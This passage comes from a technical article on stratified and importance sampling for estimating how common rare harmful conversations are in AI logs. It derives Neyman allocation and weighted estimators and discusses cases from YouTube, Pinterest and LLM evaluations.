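An auditor doesn't have to read the same fraction of every stratum. The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out the best division of a fixed number of reads in a paper on survey methods, Neyman (1934), and the result is known as Neyman allocation. The derivation needs only algebra. Write a_h for W_hσ_h and A for the sum of all the a_h. The variance is then Σ a_h²/n_h, which one can rewrite as

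Σ a_h²/n_h = A²/n + Σ n_h(a_h/n_h − A/n)².

We can check this by expanding the square on the right. Summed over h, its three terms are Σ a_h²/n_h, −2A²/n and A²/n, because the n_h add up to n. The last two cancel the A²/n in front, leaving the left-hand side.

The term A²/n does not depend on how the auditor divides the reads. The other term is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if a_h/n_h equals A/n in every stratum. The best allocation is therefore

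n_h = n × W_hσ_h/Σ W_kσ_k,

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the strata, and the variance falls to (Σ W_hσ_h)²/n. A stratum gets more reads if it is large or if its labels vary a lot.

The same algebra covers strata that take different amounts of time to read. Suppose that a conversation in stratum h takes c_h minutes and that the reviewers have C minutes in all. Let s_h = c_hn_h be the time spent on the stratum. The variance is then Σ (a_h√c_h)²/s_h, which has the same form as before, so the best choice is to make s_h proportional to a_h√c_h. Dividing by c_h gives the number of reads:

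n_h is proportional to W_hσ_h/√c_h.

If conversations in one stratum take four times as long to read as those in another, the ratio of the first stratum's sample size to the second's should be half what it is under Neyman allocation.

The allocation formulas rarely give whole numbers. *Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms* (Wright, 2016), a US Census Bureau report, gives a procedure that avoids rounding by assigning reads one at a time. It starts with two reads in every stratum, because one read gives no information about how much the labels vary. Raising a stratum's sample from m − 1 reads to m lowers the variance of the estimate by a_h²/(m(m − 1)), so each additional read goes to the stratum where this reduction is largest.

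### Two strata in the invented log

In the invented log, the flagged stratum has a prevalence of 4% and a standard deviation of 0.196. The unflagged stratum has a prevalence of 0.0204% and a standard deviation of 0.0143. The table shows the standard error, in percentage points, for several ways of dividing the 2,000 reads.

| Design | Flagged reads | Unflagged reads | Standard error | Variance compared with simple random |
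| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple random | about 40 | about 1,960 | 0.071 | 1 |
| Proportional | 40 | 1,960 | 0.070 | 0.97 |
| Neyman | 437 | 1,563 | 0.040 | 0.32 |
| Equal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.046 | 0.42 |
| Mostly flagged | 1,800 | 200 | 0.099 | 1.98 |

Proportional allocation cuts the variance by only about 3%. The two strata have very different prevalences, but even the flagged stratum is 96% harmless, so nearly all of the variation is within strata. With a more precise classifier that flagged only 1,600 conversations, including the same 800 harmful ones, proportional allocation would cut the variance by about 40%.

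Neyman allocation cuts the variance about threefold, to that of a simple random sample of 6,200 reads. This is because, by Wright's formula, one more flagged read under proportional allocation would lower the variance about 180 times as much as one more unflagged read. Moving reads to the flagged stratum narrows this gap, and at 437 flagged and 1,563 unflagged reads, one more read would lower the variance equally in either stratum.

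More than three quarters of the reads still go to the unflagged stratum, where only one conversation in 4,900 is harmful, because it has 49 times as many conversations as the flagged stratum while the standard deviation of its labels is only about 14 times smaller. When harms are rare, a stratum's share of the reads is approximately proportional to the square root of the product of its size and its number of harmful conversations. This gives √(20,000 × 800) = 4,000 for the flagged stratum and √(980,000 × 200) = 14,000 for the unflagged one. Harmful conversations are rare in the unflagged stratum, but if the auditor reads 1,563 of its 980,000 conversations, each harmful one found adds 627 to the estimated number of harmful conversations.

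Suppose another classifier also flags 20,000 conversations but catches 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones. Neyman allocation now assigns 756 reads to the flagged stratum and 1,244 to the unflagged one. The standard error falls to 0.025 points, and the variance is nearly eight times lower than with simple random sampling. Most of this improvement comes from the unflagged stratum, which has only 50 harmful conversations.

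Differences in reading time can change the best allocation. If a flagged conversation takes 12 minutes to judge and an unflagged one takes three, an auditor with 6,000 minutes gets the lowest standard error, 0.049 points, by judging 179 flagged and 1,284 unflagged conversations. Keeping to Neyman's ratio would give a standard error of 0.052 points in the same time.

### Getting the allocation wrong

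The auditor needs each stratum's standard deviation to calculate the allocation, but that depends on the prevalence, which the auditor is trying to estimate. The auditor therefore has to guess the standard deviations from last month's labels or a small pilot sample.

A rough guess is enough. In the invented log, any number of flagged reads between 250 and 750 gives a standard error within about 5% of the minimum. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, a study published by Statistics Canada, proves that a flat region of this kind surrounds the best compromise between proportional and Neyman allocation.

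However, Neyman warned that adjusting the allocation on a bad guess can give a larger variance than proportional allocation. In the last row of the table, an auditor who trusts the classifier and reads 1,800 flagged conversations gets about twice the variance of a simple random sample. The auditor probably won't notice, because 96% of such samples contain no unflagged positive, which makes the results look very precise.

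Neyman advised against assuming that a stratum can be skipped because only a small percentage of its members belong to the group being studied. In a survey of the Polish working class, workers might make up 60% of the people in one stratum and 5% in another. If the second stratum is large, it may contain just as many workers, and their families may live quite differently from those in the first. Unflagged harmful conversations may also differ from flagged ones. For example, a classifier trained on English-language requests for weapons might miss the same requests in another language.

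An allocation that suits one harm may not suit another. Suppose the auditor uses the same 437 and 1,563 reads to estimate a second harm that also has a prevalence of 0.1% but is unrelated to the flags. The variance of that estimate will be about 23% higher than with a simple random sample. Neyman recommended proportional allocation for surveys where nobody knows in advance which traits will matter.

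Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) give similar advice for AI evaluations in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They tested different sampling plans on model answers that already had human labels and automatic scores. Unequal allocation sometimes reduced the error substantially, but increased it when human labels varied among answers with confident scores. They suggest grouping answers with similar scores and starting with proportional allocation, which samples each group in proportion to its size. However, the outcomes they studied, such as which of two answers people prefer, are not rare. An auditor looking for a harm that occurs in 0.1% of conversations gains almost nothing from proportional allocation, and so has more reason to risk unequal allocation.

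### What the classifier misses

The standard error of 0.040 points is an average over all possible samples. It doesn't show that the auditor's estimate for the unflagged stratum, though right on average, is almost never close to the true number of 200 harmful conversations in any one sample. The 1,563 unflagged conversations the auditor reads include only 0.32 harmful ones on average. About 73% of the time they include none, and the estimate is zero. About 23% of the time they include exactly one, and the estimate is 627.

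In a typical sample, an auditor finds 17 harmful conversations among the flagged ones they read and none among the unflagged ones, which gives an estimated prevalence of 0.078%. The estimated variance for the unflagged stratum is then zero, so the textbook 95% interval, 0.042% to 0.114%, reflects only sampling error among the flagged conversations. Intervals calculated this way contain the true prevalence in about 83% of all possible samples instead of 95%, and nearly all of the misses come from samples with no harmful unflagged conversations.

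The rule of three gives an upper bound for the unflagged stratum. With no harmful conversations among the 1,563 read, up to 0.19% of the stratum could be harmful. That is about 1,880 conversations, or 0.19 points of prevalence in the whole log, almost twice the true total. Adding the 97.5% upper bounds for the two strata gives a conservative 95% upper bound of about 0.35% on the overall prevalence. A simple random sample of 2,000 with two positives gives an upper bound of 0.31%, so an auditor who has to show that prevalence is below some limit may gain nothing by stratifying.

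A better classifier doesn't solve this. With the classifier that catches 950 of the 1,000 harmful conversations, the unflagged reads contain no positive about 94% of the time, and the upper bound on what it misses is 0.24 points. Although this classifier misses only 50 conversations, the bound is worse than before because Neyman allocation moves reads away from the unflagged stratum. Stratification gives a sharper estimate of the harm that the classifier catches, but limiting the harm that it misses still takes many reads. To show that a classifier misses no more than 100 harmful conversations, reviewers would have to read about 29,400 unflagged conversations without finding a harmful one.

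Lawyers met this problem when they began using software to search millions of documents for the ones relevant to a lawsuit. They wanted to know the software's recall, the share of relevant documents it finds. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, points out that a small sample of the documents the software didn't select may contain nothing relevant, which makes the recall look perfect. This gives people who evaluate their own search an incentive to keep the sample small. In the invented log, the classifier's recall is 80%, but 73% of auditors would estimate it at 100%.

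The estimate can be misleading even when the sample contains positives. In one of Webber's examples, a search returns 2,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant, and misses another 3,000 relevant documents among the 100,000 it leaves behind, so its true recall is 25%. Reading a random 100 documents from each group gives an estimate that averages 31%. The average is too high because recall is a ratio, and finding too few relevant documents in the sample from the second group raises the estimate more than finding too many lowers it.

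Webber compared several intervals for recall and found that the normal approximation then in use often had poor coverage. The best was a Bayesian method that puts a separate probability distribution on the number of relevant documents in each group, draws many pairs of values from the two distributions and calculates the recall for each pair. For the auditor with 17 flagged positives and no unflagged ones, the 95% interval would run from about 32% to nearly 100%. This width is appropriate because 1,563 clean reads provide little information about the classifier's recall.

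### Stratifying after the draw

If a classifier becomes available only after reviewers have read a simple random sample, the auditor can still use it through post-stratification, which means sorting the sampled conversations into strata and applying the same weighted average. *Some Stratified Sampling Plans in Replicated Designs* (1959) includes a plan of this kind, in which the sampler draws the sample, classifies the sampled units and uses all of them.

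For example, suppose a random sample of 2,000 conversations contains 52 flagged conversations instead of the expected 40, and two of the flagged conversations are the only harmful ones in the sample. The plain estimate is 2/2,000, or 0.1%. The auditor knows that flagged conversations make up 2% of the log, not 2.6% as in the sample, so the post-stratified estimate is 0.02 × 2/52, or 0.077%.

Post-stratification corrects for an unlucky mix of strata, but it can't increase the number of flagged conversations that the reviewers read. At best, its variance is close to that of proportional allocation. In the invented log it lowers the variance by only about 1%, because the sample contains so few flagged conversations that random variation in their number cancels most of the 3% gain from proportional allocation. It still takes little extra work if the classifier has already run on the whole log.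 The auditor should choose the strata without looking at the labels, because seeing them would make it easy to pick the grouping that gives the most welcome result.

The 1959 paper also describes a method for when classifying every unit is too expensive. The auditor sets a quota for each stratum, draws units one at a time, classifies each one and discards it if its stratum's quota is already full. For a log of a million conversations, this would mean running an expensive classifier on only a few thousand. The auditor would still need to know or estimate each stratum's size.

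### How many strata, and where to cut

Many classifiers give each conversation a risk score instead of a yes-or-no flag. The auditor can then divide the range of scores into any number of strata.

*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) shows that, under proportional allocation, the choice of strata affects the error only through how much predicted outcomes vary within each stratum. If the prediction is good, items can therefore be grouped by it alone, without also grouping them by content. The paper forms the groups with k-means, an algorithm that keeps scores close to their group's average. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) notes that the best boundaries usually depend on how the auditor will divide the reads among the strata, and that finding them exactly takes complicated calculations, so most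 methods approximate them.

One common approximation is the cumulative square-root rule. The auditor sorts the scores into many narrow bins, takes the square root of the number of items in each, keeps a running total of these square roots, and places a stratum boundary each time the total grows by a fixed amount. Crowded parts of the range get narrower strata, but the square root limits how many boundaries fall there.

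For a rare harm, the most useful cuts are often among the conversations that the classifier did not flag. Suppose that the auditor splits the flagged stratum into the 2,000 highest scores, with 600 harmful conversations, and the other 18,000, with 200. With Neyman allocation, the standard error falls from 0.040 to 0.038 points. Now suppose that the auditor instead splits the unflagged stratum into 80,000 near misses with 150 harmful conversations and 900,000 others with 50. The standard error falls to 0.032 points, because the unflagged stratum was the main source of variance. (This doesn't improve the upper bound. The bottom stratum gets about 950 reads, which almost never contain a positive.)

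With ten strata of equal size, the 20,000 flagged conversations and the 80,000 near misses would all fall in the top stratum. If the other 50 harmful conversations were spread evenly over the remaining nine, the standard error would be 0.037 points, slightly lower than with the two original strata but higher than with these three.

Before any labels exist, the auditor can compare possible sets of strata only by their scores. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) picks the set whose average scores differ most between strata. To keep the variance estimates stable, it excludes any set whose largest stratum is more than ten times the size of its smallest, or that has a stratum with fewer than 100 items. The ten-to-one limit would exclude the flagged and unflagged strata of the invented log, where the ratio is 49. Very unequal strata are hard to avoid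 when harms are rare, because the aim is to separate a small group with most of the harm from everything else.

Using more strata also leaves fewer reads in each, which makes it harder to estimate how much the labels vary within a stratum. The tests below used between five and ten strata.

### Tests on real data

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) argues that platforms should report recall, the share of harmful content that they remove, along with the share of removals that are correct. To estimate recall, a platform has to find out how much harmful content its filter leaves up. In an early test of stratified sampling for harmful content, the paper simulated this problem with 1.7 million news comments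 that people had already rated for toxicity. A simple keyword filter caught only a third of the toxic comments, and 4.1% of the comments it left up were toxic. The task was to estimate that 4.1% to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence.

They sorted the remaining comments into strata with a separate classifier, a small language model they had trained on toxic and harmless comments. The best combinations of strata and allocation needed up to half as many labels as simple random sampling, and the worst saved no labels. They recommend strata of equal size and a pilot sample from each to estimate its standard deviation. At lower prevalences, using more strata gave worse results because each stratum got too few pilot labels.

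The paper also tested the method on six Reddit forums, with eight strata per forum and 50 pilot labels per stratum. It projected from these small pilots that stratification would reduce the labels needed to estimate the rate of personal attacks by 15% to 42%. On the legal advice forum, 1.5% of comments were personal attacks, which is six positives among 400 labels. The published interval for that forum, 1.25% to 1.75%, also looks much too narrow. It extends only 17% of the estimate to either side, but by the paper's own calculation, getting within 20% would take about 5,000 labels.

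*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating a language model's test score without marking all of its answers. A smaller, cheaper model first answers each question ten times. Questions that get the same answer every time form one stratum, and the rest are divided into four strata by how much the answers disagree. The method also uses the amount of agreement in place of the unknown standard deviations in Neyman's formula. On four benchmarks, it needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than simple random sampling for the same error (22.9% fewer on average).

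The table compares allocation rules on one benchmark of 3,000 questions, with the strata held fixed and budgets from 50 to 800 labels. It shows the average squared error as a percentage of that for simple random sampling.

| Allocation | Squared error |
| --- | --- |
| Equal | 90.9% |
| Proportional | 91.4% |
| Approximate Neyman | 83.7% |
| Neyman with the true standard deviations | 82.8% |

The approximation did almost as well as the true values, though small differences here may be noise. At a budget of 100 labels, it beat the true Neyman allocation by five points, which should happen only through chance or rounding. Small differences may also be noise in the comparison of two, three, five and eight strata, where five did best with 83.7% and eight came close with 85.5%.

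An auditor of rare harms should not copy their allocation rule unchanged. They added 0.75 to each stratum's estimated standard deviation so that strata where the small model's predictions seemed certain would still get enough reads. The standard deviation of yes-or-no labels is never above 0.5, so the added 0.75 outweighs any difference between strata and keeps the allocation close to proportional. In the invented log, the same rule would give the flagged stratum only about 49 reads, even with the true standard deviations.

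The largest savings came from a study of knowledge graphs, which are databases of simple facts such as which team an athlete plays for. In *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026) estimated the share of facts that are correct. They asked four language models to judge every fact, averaged the votes for all the facts about the same subject, and used the cumulative square-root rule to form up to ten strata. They merged strata with no variation in their scores into neighbouring ones. They then sampled proportionally from the strata until the margin of error was at most five percentage points, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times.

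| Database | Correct facts | Labels needed without strata | With strata from model votes | With ideal strata |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NELL | 91% | 116 | 54 | 42 |
| DBpedia | 85% | 224 | 195 | 46 |
| FactBench | 28% | 252 | 200 | 102 |

The ideal strata use the true accuracy for each subject, which nobody would know in practice. The older idea of sorting subjects by how many facts the database holds about them worked little better on NELL and DBpedia than sorting them at random. Reviewers spent 11% to 54% less time than with these older methods. For three databases of 20 million facts each, the researchers had the language models judge only 50,000 facts and trained small models to imitate them on the rest. Using the small models reduced the number of labels by about 8% to 15%.

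The language models estimated accuracy poorly on their own. One of them put the accuracy of DBpedia at 47% instead of 85%. Using the same votes only to form strata removes this bias, because the estimate rests on human labels. But stratifying helps little when the votes carry little information. Stratification saved so few labels on DBpedia because the strata explained only 6% of the variation in accuracy between subjects, compared with 35% on NELL.

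## Importance sampling

In importance sampling, each conversation's chance of selection depends on its own risk score, whereas stratified sampling gives every conversation in a group the same chance. The auditor reads likely positives more often and gives each one less weight in the estimate. To do this, the auditor must choose a rule that sets the chances from the scores and an estimator that corrects for the unequal chances. The correction works even when the scores are poor, but a bad rule can make the estimate much less precise than simple random sampling would.

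### Estimators for unequal chances

Let y_i be 1 if conversation i is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let N be the number of conversations in the log. Suppose that a program makes n separate draws, each of which picks conversation i with probability q_i. These probabilities add up to 1 over the log, and the same conversation can come up more than once. The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator of the prevalence is

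(1/(nN)) × Σ y_i/q_i,

where the sum runs over the draws. If all the chances are equal, q_i is 1/N and the formula gives the plain share of draws that are harmful.

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator uses each conversation's inclusion probability, π_i, instead of its chance on a single draw. It also works for designs that never pick a conversation twice:

(1/N) × Σ y_i/π_i.

Here the sum runs over the distinct conversations in the sample, and each harmful one counts for its weight, 1/π_i. The Hájek estimator, also called the ratio estimator, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the size of the log:

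Σ (y_i/π_i) / Σ (1/π_i).

The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator is unbiased because each draw picks conversation i with probability q_i and contributes y_i/q_i. The average contribution is therefore Σ q_i × y_i/q_i = Σ y_i, the number of harmful conversations in the log. The argument for Horvitz–Thompson is the same as for a simple random sample, since conversation i contributes y_i/π_i with probability π_i, or y_i on average. Neither proof depends on the accuracy of the risk score, so a useless or even inverted score causes no bias. Both proofs require every harmful conversation to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. Since the auditor doesn't know which conversations are harmful, every conversation in the log needs such a chance.

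The ratio estimator is slightly biased. Its error is the sample sum of (y_i − p)/π_i divided by the sum of the weights, where p is the true prevalence. The numerator is zero on average because the differences y_i − p add up to zero over the log. But the sum of the weights varies from sample to sample and may be large when the numerator is positive, which biases the estimate. This bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the standard error only in proportion to 1/√n, so the bias soon becomes negligible relative to the standard error as n grows.

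Penn State's online lesson *Unequal Probability Sampling* checks the two unbiased estimators on three farms that produce 11, 6 and 25 units of wheat, or 42 in total. Each of two draws selects one of the farms, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Both estimates of the total average 42 over the nine possible outcomes. The variance is 35 for Hansen–Hurwitz and 146 for Horvitz–Thompson, which ignores the second draw when the same farm comes up twice. In a log of a million conversations, repeats are rare and the two estimators nearly agree.

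*Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2026) lists three situations in which the ratio estimator has a lower variance than Horvitz–Thompson: the values are all close to their mean, the sample size varies by chance, or items with larger values are less likely to be selected. None of these matters much for a rare harm with a useful score. In the designs below, the choice of estimator changes the variance by less than 1%. The ratio estimator is necessary when the auditor doesn't know the total number of conversations of interest, for example when estimating the prevalence of harm among medical conversations in a log that doesn't record topics.

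### The best chances for a yes-or-no label

The variance of the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator is

(1/n) × ((1/N²) × Σ y_i/q_i − p²),

with the sum over the whole log. The auditor controls only the q_i and doesn't know the y_i. Suppose, however, that the score reveals g_i, the chance that a conversation with that score is harmful. The best available guess of the sum is then Σ g_i/q_i. If A is the sum of all the √g_i, the algebra behind Neyman allocation gives

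Σ g_i/q_i = A² + Σ q_i(√g_i/q_i − A)².

This is smallest when q_i = √g_i/A, so the best chance of selection is proportional to the square root of the chance of harm. A conversation that is 100 times as likely to be harmful as another should be 10 times as likely to enter the sample. (Neyman allocation gives almost the same answer when every g_i is small.)

It may seem more natural to sample in proportion to the chance of harm itself. In that case q_i is g_i/(Np), so every term g_i/q_i equals Np, and the N terms add up to N²p. The variance is then (p − p²)/n, which is exactly the variance with equal chances. A perfectly calibrated score, meaning one that equals the true chance of harm, gains nothing if the auditor samples in proportion to it. (The exception is a score that can rule out harm completely for some conversations, because they then drop out of the sum.)

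More generally, if the auditor makes the sampling chances proportional to g_iᵗ for some power t, the sum becomes Σ g_iᵗ × Σ g_i¹⁻ᵗ. This has the same value for t and 1 − t, so equal chances (t = 0) and proportional chances (t = 1) give the same sum. The best choice is halfway between them, at t = 1/2.

The table applies these rules to the invented log, where 4% of the 20,000 flagged conversations and 0.0204% of the 980,000 unflagged ones are harmful. The numbers of reads and positives are averages.

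| Chance of selection | Flagged reads | Unflagged reads | Positives found | Weight of an unflagged read | Standard error, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 40 | 1,960 | 2 | 500 | 0.071 |
| Square root of the chance of harm | 444 | 1,556 | 18 | 630 | 0.040 |
| Proportional to the chance of harm | 1,600 | 400 | 64 | 2,450 | 0.071 |
| Almost all flagged | 1,900 | 100 | 76 | 9,800 | 0.140 |

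With proportional chances, the auditor finds 32 times as many positives as with equal chances but gets the same standard error. Nearly all the additional positives are flagged conversations, each of which counts as only 12.5 conversations in the estimate. The other 400 reads represent 980,000 unflagged conversations. They include a positive only about 8% of the time, and each positive among them adds 2,450 to the estimated number of harmful conversations. The number of positives in a sample is therefore a poor measure of how well a design estimates prevalence, though an auditor who wants examples to study may still prefer the design that finds 64.

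*Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) derives the best chances for estimates that are ratios. For the prevalence, its formula makes q_i proportional to

√(g_i(1 − p)² + (1 − g_i)p²).

Even a conversation that is certain to be harmless has some chance of being selected, because it counts in the denominator. But at a prevalence of 0.1%, it is only a thousandth as likely to be selected as a conversation that is certain to be harmful, so the square-root rule hardly changes.

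### Too much trust in the score

The last row of the table shows what happens when an auditor samples in proportion to the chance of harm and also overrates the classifier. An auditor who believes the classifier catches 95% of harmful conversations, when it catches 80%, will use 95% of the reads on flagged conversations. That leaves only 100 reads for the unflagged conversations, so each of those reads represents 9,800 conversations.

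About 98% of such samples contain no unflagged positive. From the flagged reads, the auditor then correctly estimates about 800 harmful conversations among the flagged ones, which gives an estimated prevalence of about 0.08%. The other 2% of samples nearly always contain one unflagged positive, which raises the estimate to about 1.06%. The estimates average 0.1%, as proved, but hardly any are close to it. The standard error is twice that of simple random sampling.

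The auditor who gets 0.08% has no warning of this. The roughly 76 flagged positives make the textbook interval narrow, about 0.06% to 0.10%, but intervals calculated this way contain the true prevalence in only about 39% of samples. The auditor who gets 1.06% can at least see that the interval is very wide and that one conversation accounts for more than 90% of the estimate.

In *The Circus Example*, Basu (1971) mocks this kind of design with a story about a circus owner who wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing one. The owner wants to weigh Sambo, who was of average weight three years earlier, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on an unbiased method, so they agree to pick Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the others with probability 1/4,900. They pick Sambo, and the Horvitz–Thompson estimate for the whole herd is 100/99 of Sambo's weight.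 If they had picked Jumbo, the big elephant, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

According to Datta and Polson, the Czech statistician Jaroslav Hájek replied that the estimator is more useful when combined with a ratio. The owner knows the old weights of the whole herd. A ratio estimator multiplies their total by the chosen elephant's new weight divided by its old weight. The selection probabilities cancel, so the estimate is sensible even if Jumbo is chosen. An auditor studying a rare harm has no earlier record of how harmful each conversation was, and so has to fix the problem through the selection probabilities themselves.

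### Limits on the weights

One remedy is to mix in some equal-chance draws. The auditor picks a share λ and replaces each q_i with

λ/N + (1 − λ)q_i.

Every conversation is now at least λ times as likely to be drawn as under simple random sampling, so its weight is at most 1/λ times as large. The variance is therefore at most about 1/λ times that of simple random sampling, however inaccurate the score is.

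In the invented log, suppose the auditor who would have read 1,900 flagged conversations gives every conversation an equal chance in a fifth of the draws. The sample then contains about 1,528 flagged and 472 unflagged conversations, and the standard error falls from 0.140 to 0.065 points, slightly below that of simple random sampling. If the scores were good to begin with, mixing a fifth of equal-chance draws into the square-root design raises its standard error by less than 1%.

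Another remedy is to add a small constant, called a floor, to every score before calculating each conversation's chance of being sampled. This gives every conversation some chance, which keeps the estimate unbiased, but a tiny floor does little to improve precision. With an average score of 0.2 and a floor of 0.000001, a conversation that scores zero has about one 200,000th of the average chance, so the auditor will almost certainly never see it, even if it is harmful.

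To monitor the weights, survey statisticians use the effective sample size that Leslie Kish introduced in the 1960s:

(Σ w_i)²/Σ w_i²,

where w_i is the weight of sampled item i. It equals the number of reads if all the weights are the same and falls as they become more unequal. For the 2,000 reads in the table, it is 2,000 with equal chances, about 1,620 with the square-root rule, 416 with proportional chances and 104 when nearly all the reads are flagged.

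For the harm that the classifier targets, the square-root design is as precise as about 6,200 random reads. Kish's formula gives only 1,620 because it assumes that the weights are unrelated to the labels, and importance sampling is useful only when they are related. The formula does show how well the same sample measures a harm that is unrelated to the score, which matters to anyone who wants to use one sample for twenty kinds of harm. An auditor who reads 1,600 flagged and 400 unflagged conversations estimates the prevalence of such a harm only as precisely as someone who reads 416 at random.

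### Turning scores into chances at YouTube

The square-root rule requires the chance of harm at each score, and a classifier's output usually isn't that chance. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes how Google handles this when estimating how many YouTube videos break the site's rules. Developers often train a classifier on data with extra positives, because there would otherwise be too few to learn from, and this inflates its scores. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* also found that relying on a model's own probabilities can lead to overconfidence, especially when those probabilities are very high or very low.

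YouTube's analysts can instead estimate the chance of harm from past labels, either by fitting a smooth curve that relates scores to labels or by sorting the scores into a few buckets and calculating the share of positives in each. If some items were more likely to be sampled for labeling than others, the analysts have to weight the labels to correct for this. When harms are rare, a low-scoring bucket may contain no past positives, and if analysts then estimate its chance of harm as zero, they will never sample from it again. A fitted curve avoids this by extending the pattern from higher scores, although that pattern may not hold at low scores.

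The chances can also change over time. People who upload forbidden videos may learn to make ones that the classifier misses, which moves harm into the low scores. Liu recommends giving more weight to recent labels and mixing in draws from the target distribution, with λ between 0.1 and 0.5. (The target distribution gives each video an equal chance if the analysts are counting videos, or a chance proportional to its views if they are counting views.)

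Late reviews can bias the result. Suppose reviewers of the invented log read the flagged conversations first because the worst content is urgent. When the monthly figure is due, they have finished all 444 flagged conversations but only 800 of the 1,556 unflagged ones. If the auditor uses the planned weights and divides by the 1,244 finished reads instead of 2,000, the estimate will average 0.145% instead of 0.1%. The ratio estimator is even further off, averaging about 0.17%. Post-stratification by score level still averages 0.1% as long as missing reviews are unrelated to harm within a level. Liu prefers post-stratification for this reason.

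Confidence intervals need the same care as with stratified samples. In one of Liu's simulations with 1,000 reads, samples with no positives in the low-risk group gave standard errors that were 40% too small on average. Importance sampling makes such samples more common because it assigns fewer reads to that group. In another simulation with five score levels, the textbook interval performed poorly with fewer than about 100,000 reads. The Jeffreys interval tended to be too high. A version of the Wilson interval for stratified samples worked best, with coverage slightly above 95%.

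For YouTube, importance sampling with post-stratification more than tripled the number of positives in the sample and narrowed the intervals by more than 30%. Reviewing three times as many random videos would also have tripled the positives, but it would have narrowed the intervals by about 42%. The 30% reduction is still worthwhile, because random sampling would need about twice as many reviews to achieve it.

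### Pinterest's daily samples

Dobi and colleagues describe a similar system that has run every day for more than a year at Pinterest, where prevalence is a share of views. Each item's chance of selection depends on a weight:

weight = viewsᵃ × (scoreᵇ + ε).

The score comes from the models that Pinterest uses to enforce its rules, and ε is a small floor. Items without a score get the day's median score, so new content isn't left out. In production, both exponents are 1, so the views cancel out of the ratio estimator and each sampled item has weight 1/(score + ε).

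Tens of millions of items can receive views in a day, and the program samples them in a single pass with weighted reservoir sampling. For each item, it draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates −ln(U)/weight. It keeps the m items with the smallest results, where m is the number of items it can label. Items with larger weights tend to get smaller results, so they are more likely to be kept. The program holds only m items in memory. It also saves the largest result it kept, which analysts can later use to approximate each item's inclusion probability.

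The saved data include each sampled item's views by country and part of the site, so analysts can estimate prevalence for any of these segments from the same sample. They use the segment's total number of views if the logs contain it, and the ratio estimator otherwise.

Across three policy areas, sampling with the scores found 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many positives as sampling by views alone. Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential and doesn't report how much narrower the production intervals became. We can't infer this from the increase in positives, because proportional chances in the invented log produced 32 times as many positives with no gain in precision.

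The better evidence on precision comes from a simulation with 300,000 items and a prevalence of about 0.5%. The researchers drew 500 samples of 10,000 items for each value of the score exponent.

| Score exponent | Positives in the sample | Interval width compared with ignoring the score | Effective sample size, as a share of labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 54% | 43% |
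| 2 | about 5% | about 46% | 8% |
| 4 | 20% | about 157% | about 1% |

An exponent of 1 makes the interval 46% narrower than sampling without a score. Raising the exponent to 4 makes the interval 2.9 times as wide as it is at 1, even though a fifth of the sampled items are positive. The researchers recommend the smallest exponent that yields enough positives.

An exponent of 1 means sampling in proportion to the score, which gains nothing if the score is a calibrated chance of harm. Pinterest's simulation gains because its scores are far from calibrated. Harmless items average about 0.2 and harmful ones about 0.8, so a typical harmful item is only four times as likely to be sampled as a typical harmless one. The simulation's settings imply that an item scoring 0.8 has a 72% chance of being harmful, while one scoring 0.2 has a chance of about 1 in 100,000. The best rule, sampling in proportion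 to the square root of the true chance, would make the first item about 270 times as likely to be selected as the second, so the raw scores favour risky items too little. Sampling in proportion to the true chance itself would make the first item about 73,000 times as likely to be selected. If Pinterest recalibrated its scores and kept the exponent at 1, it could therefore lose the whole benefit.

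The failure at an exponent of 4 comes mainly from harmless items with very low scores. An item with a score of 0.02 gets 160,000 times the weight of one with a score of 0.4. The ratio estimator divides by the sum of the weights, which a few such items can dominate. Dividing by the known total number of views instead would avoid this in the simulation, where fewer than one in 5,000 harmful items score below 0.2. Real classifiers give low scores to a larger share of harmful items. When those scores are very low, the harmful items get large weights too, and knowing the total doesn't help.

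The researchers also simulated scores that get worse over time, as they might when people post new kinds of content. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the intervals became 27% wider with moderate drift and 63% wider with severe drift. Even with severe drift, the intervals were about 12% narrower than with no score. The effective sample size changed little, from 43% of the labels to 49% under severe drift, while the share of positives in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%. Pinterest therefore monitors both the effective sample size and the share of positives. When it replaces a scoring model, it runs the old and new versions side by side and checks that the estimates agree within their margins of error.

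For alerts, Pinterest compares seven-day averages. If errors on different days are independent, the smallest relative change it can reliably detect is about 0.76 times the half-width of the daily 95% interval, divided by the prevalence.

| Policy area | Labels per day | Detectable change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50,000 | 6.0% |
| B | 100,000 | 6.5% |
| C | 10,000 | 5.0% |

These figures don't apply to very rare harms. Under the formula, detecting a 5% change requires at least about 800 positives a day. Area C has 10,000 labels, and using the scores multiplies its share of positives by 10.8, so at least about 0.8% of its views must break the rule, which is eight times the prevalence in the invented log.

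### Rare answers to a single prompt

Researchers also use importance sampling to estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to one particular prompt. They sample from the answers the model could write, which are far too many to list, instead of from a log of answers it has written.

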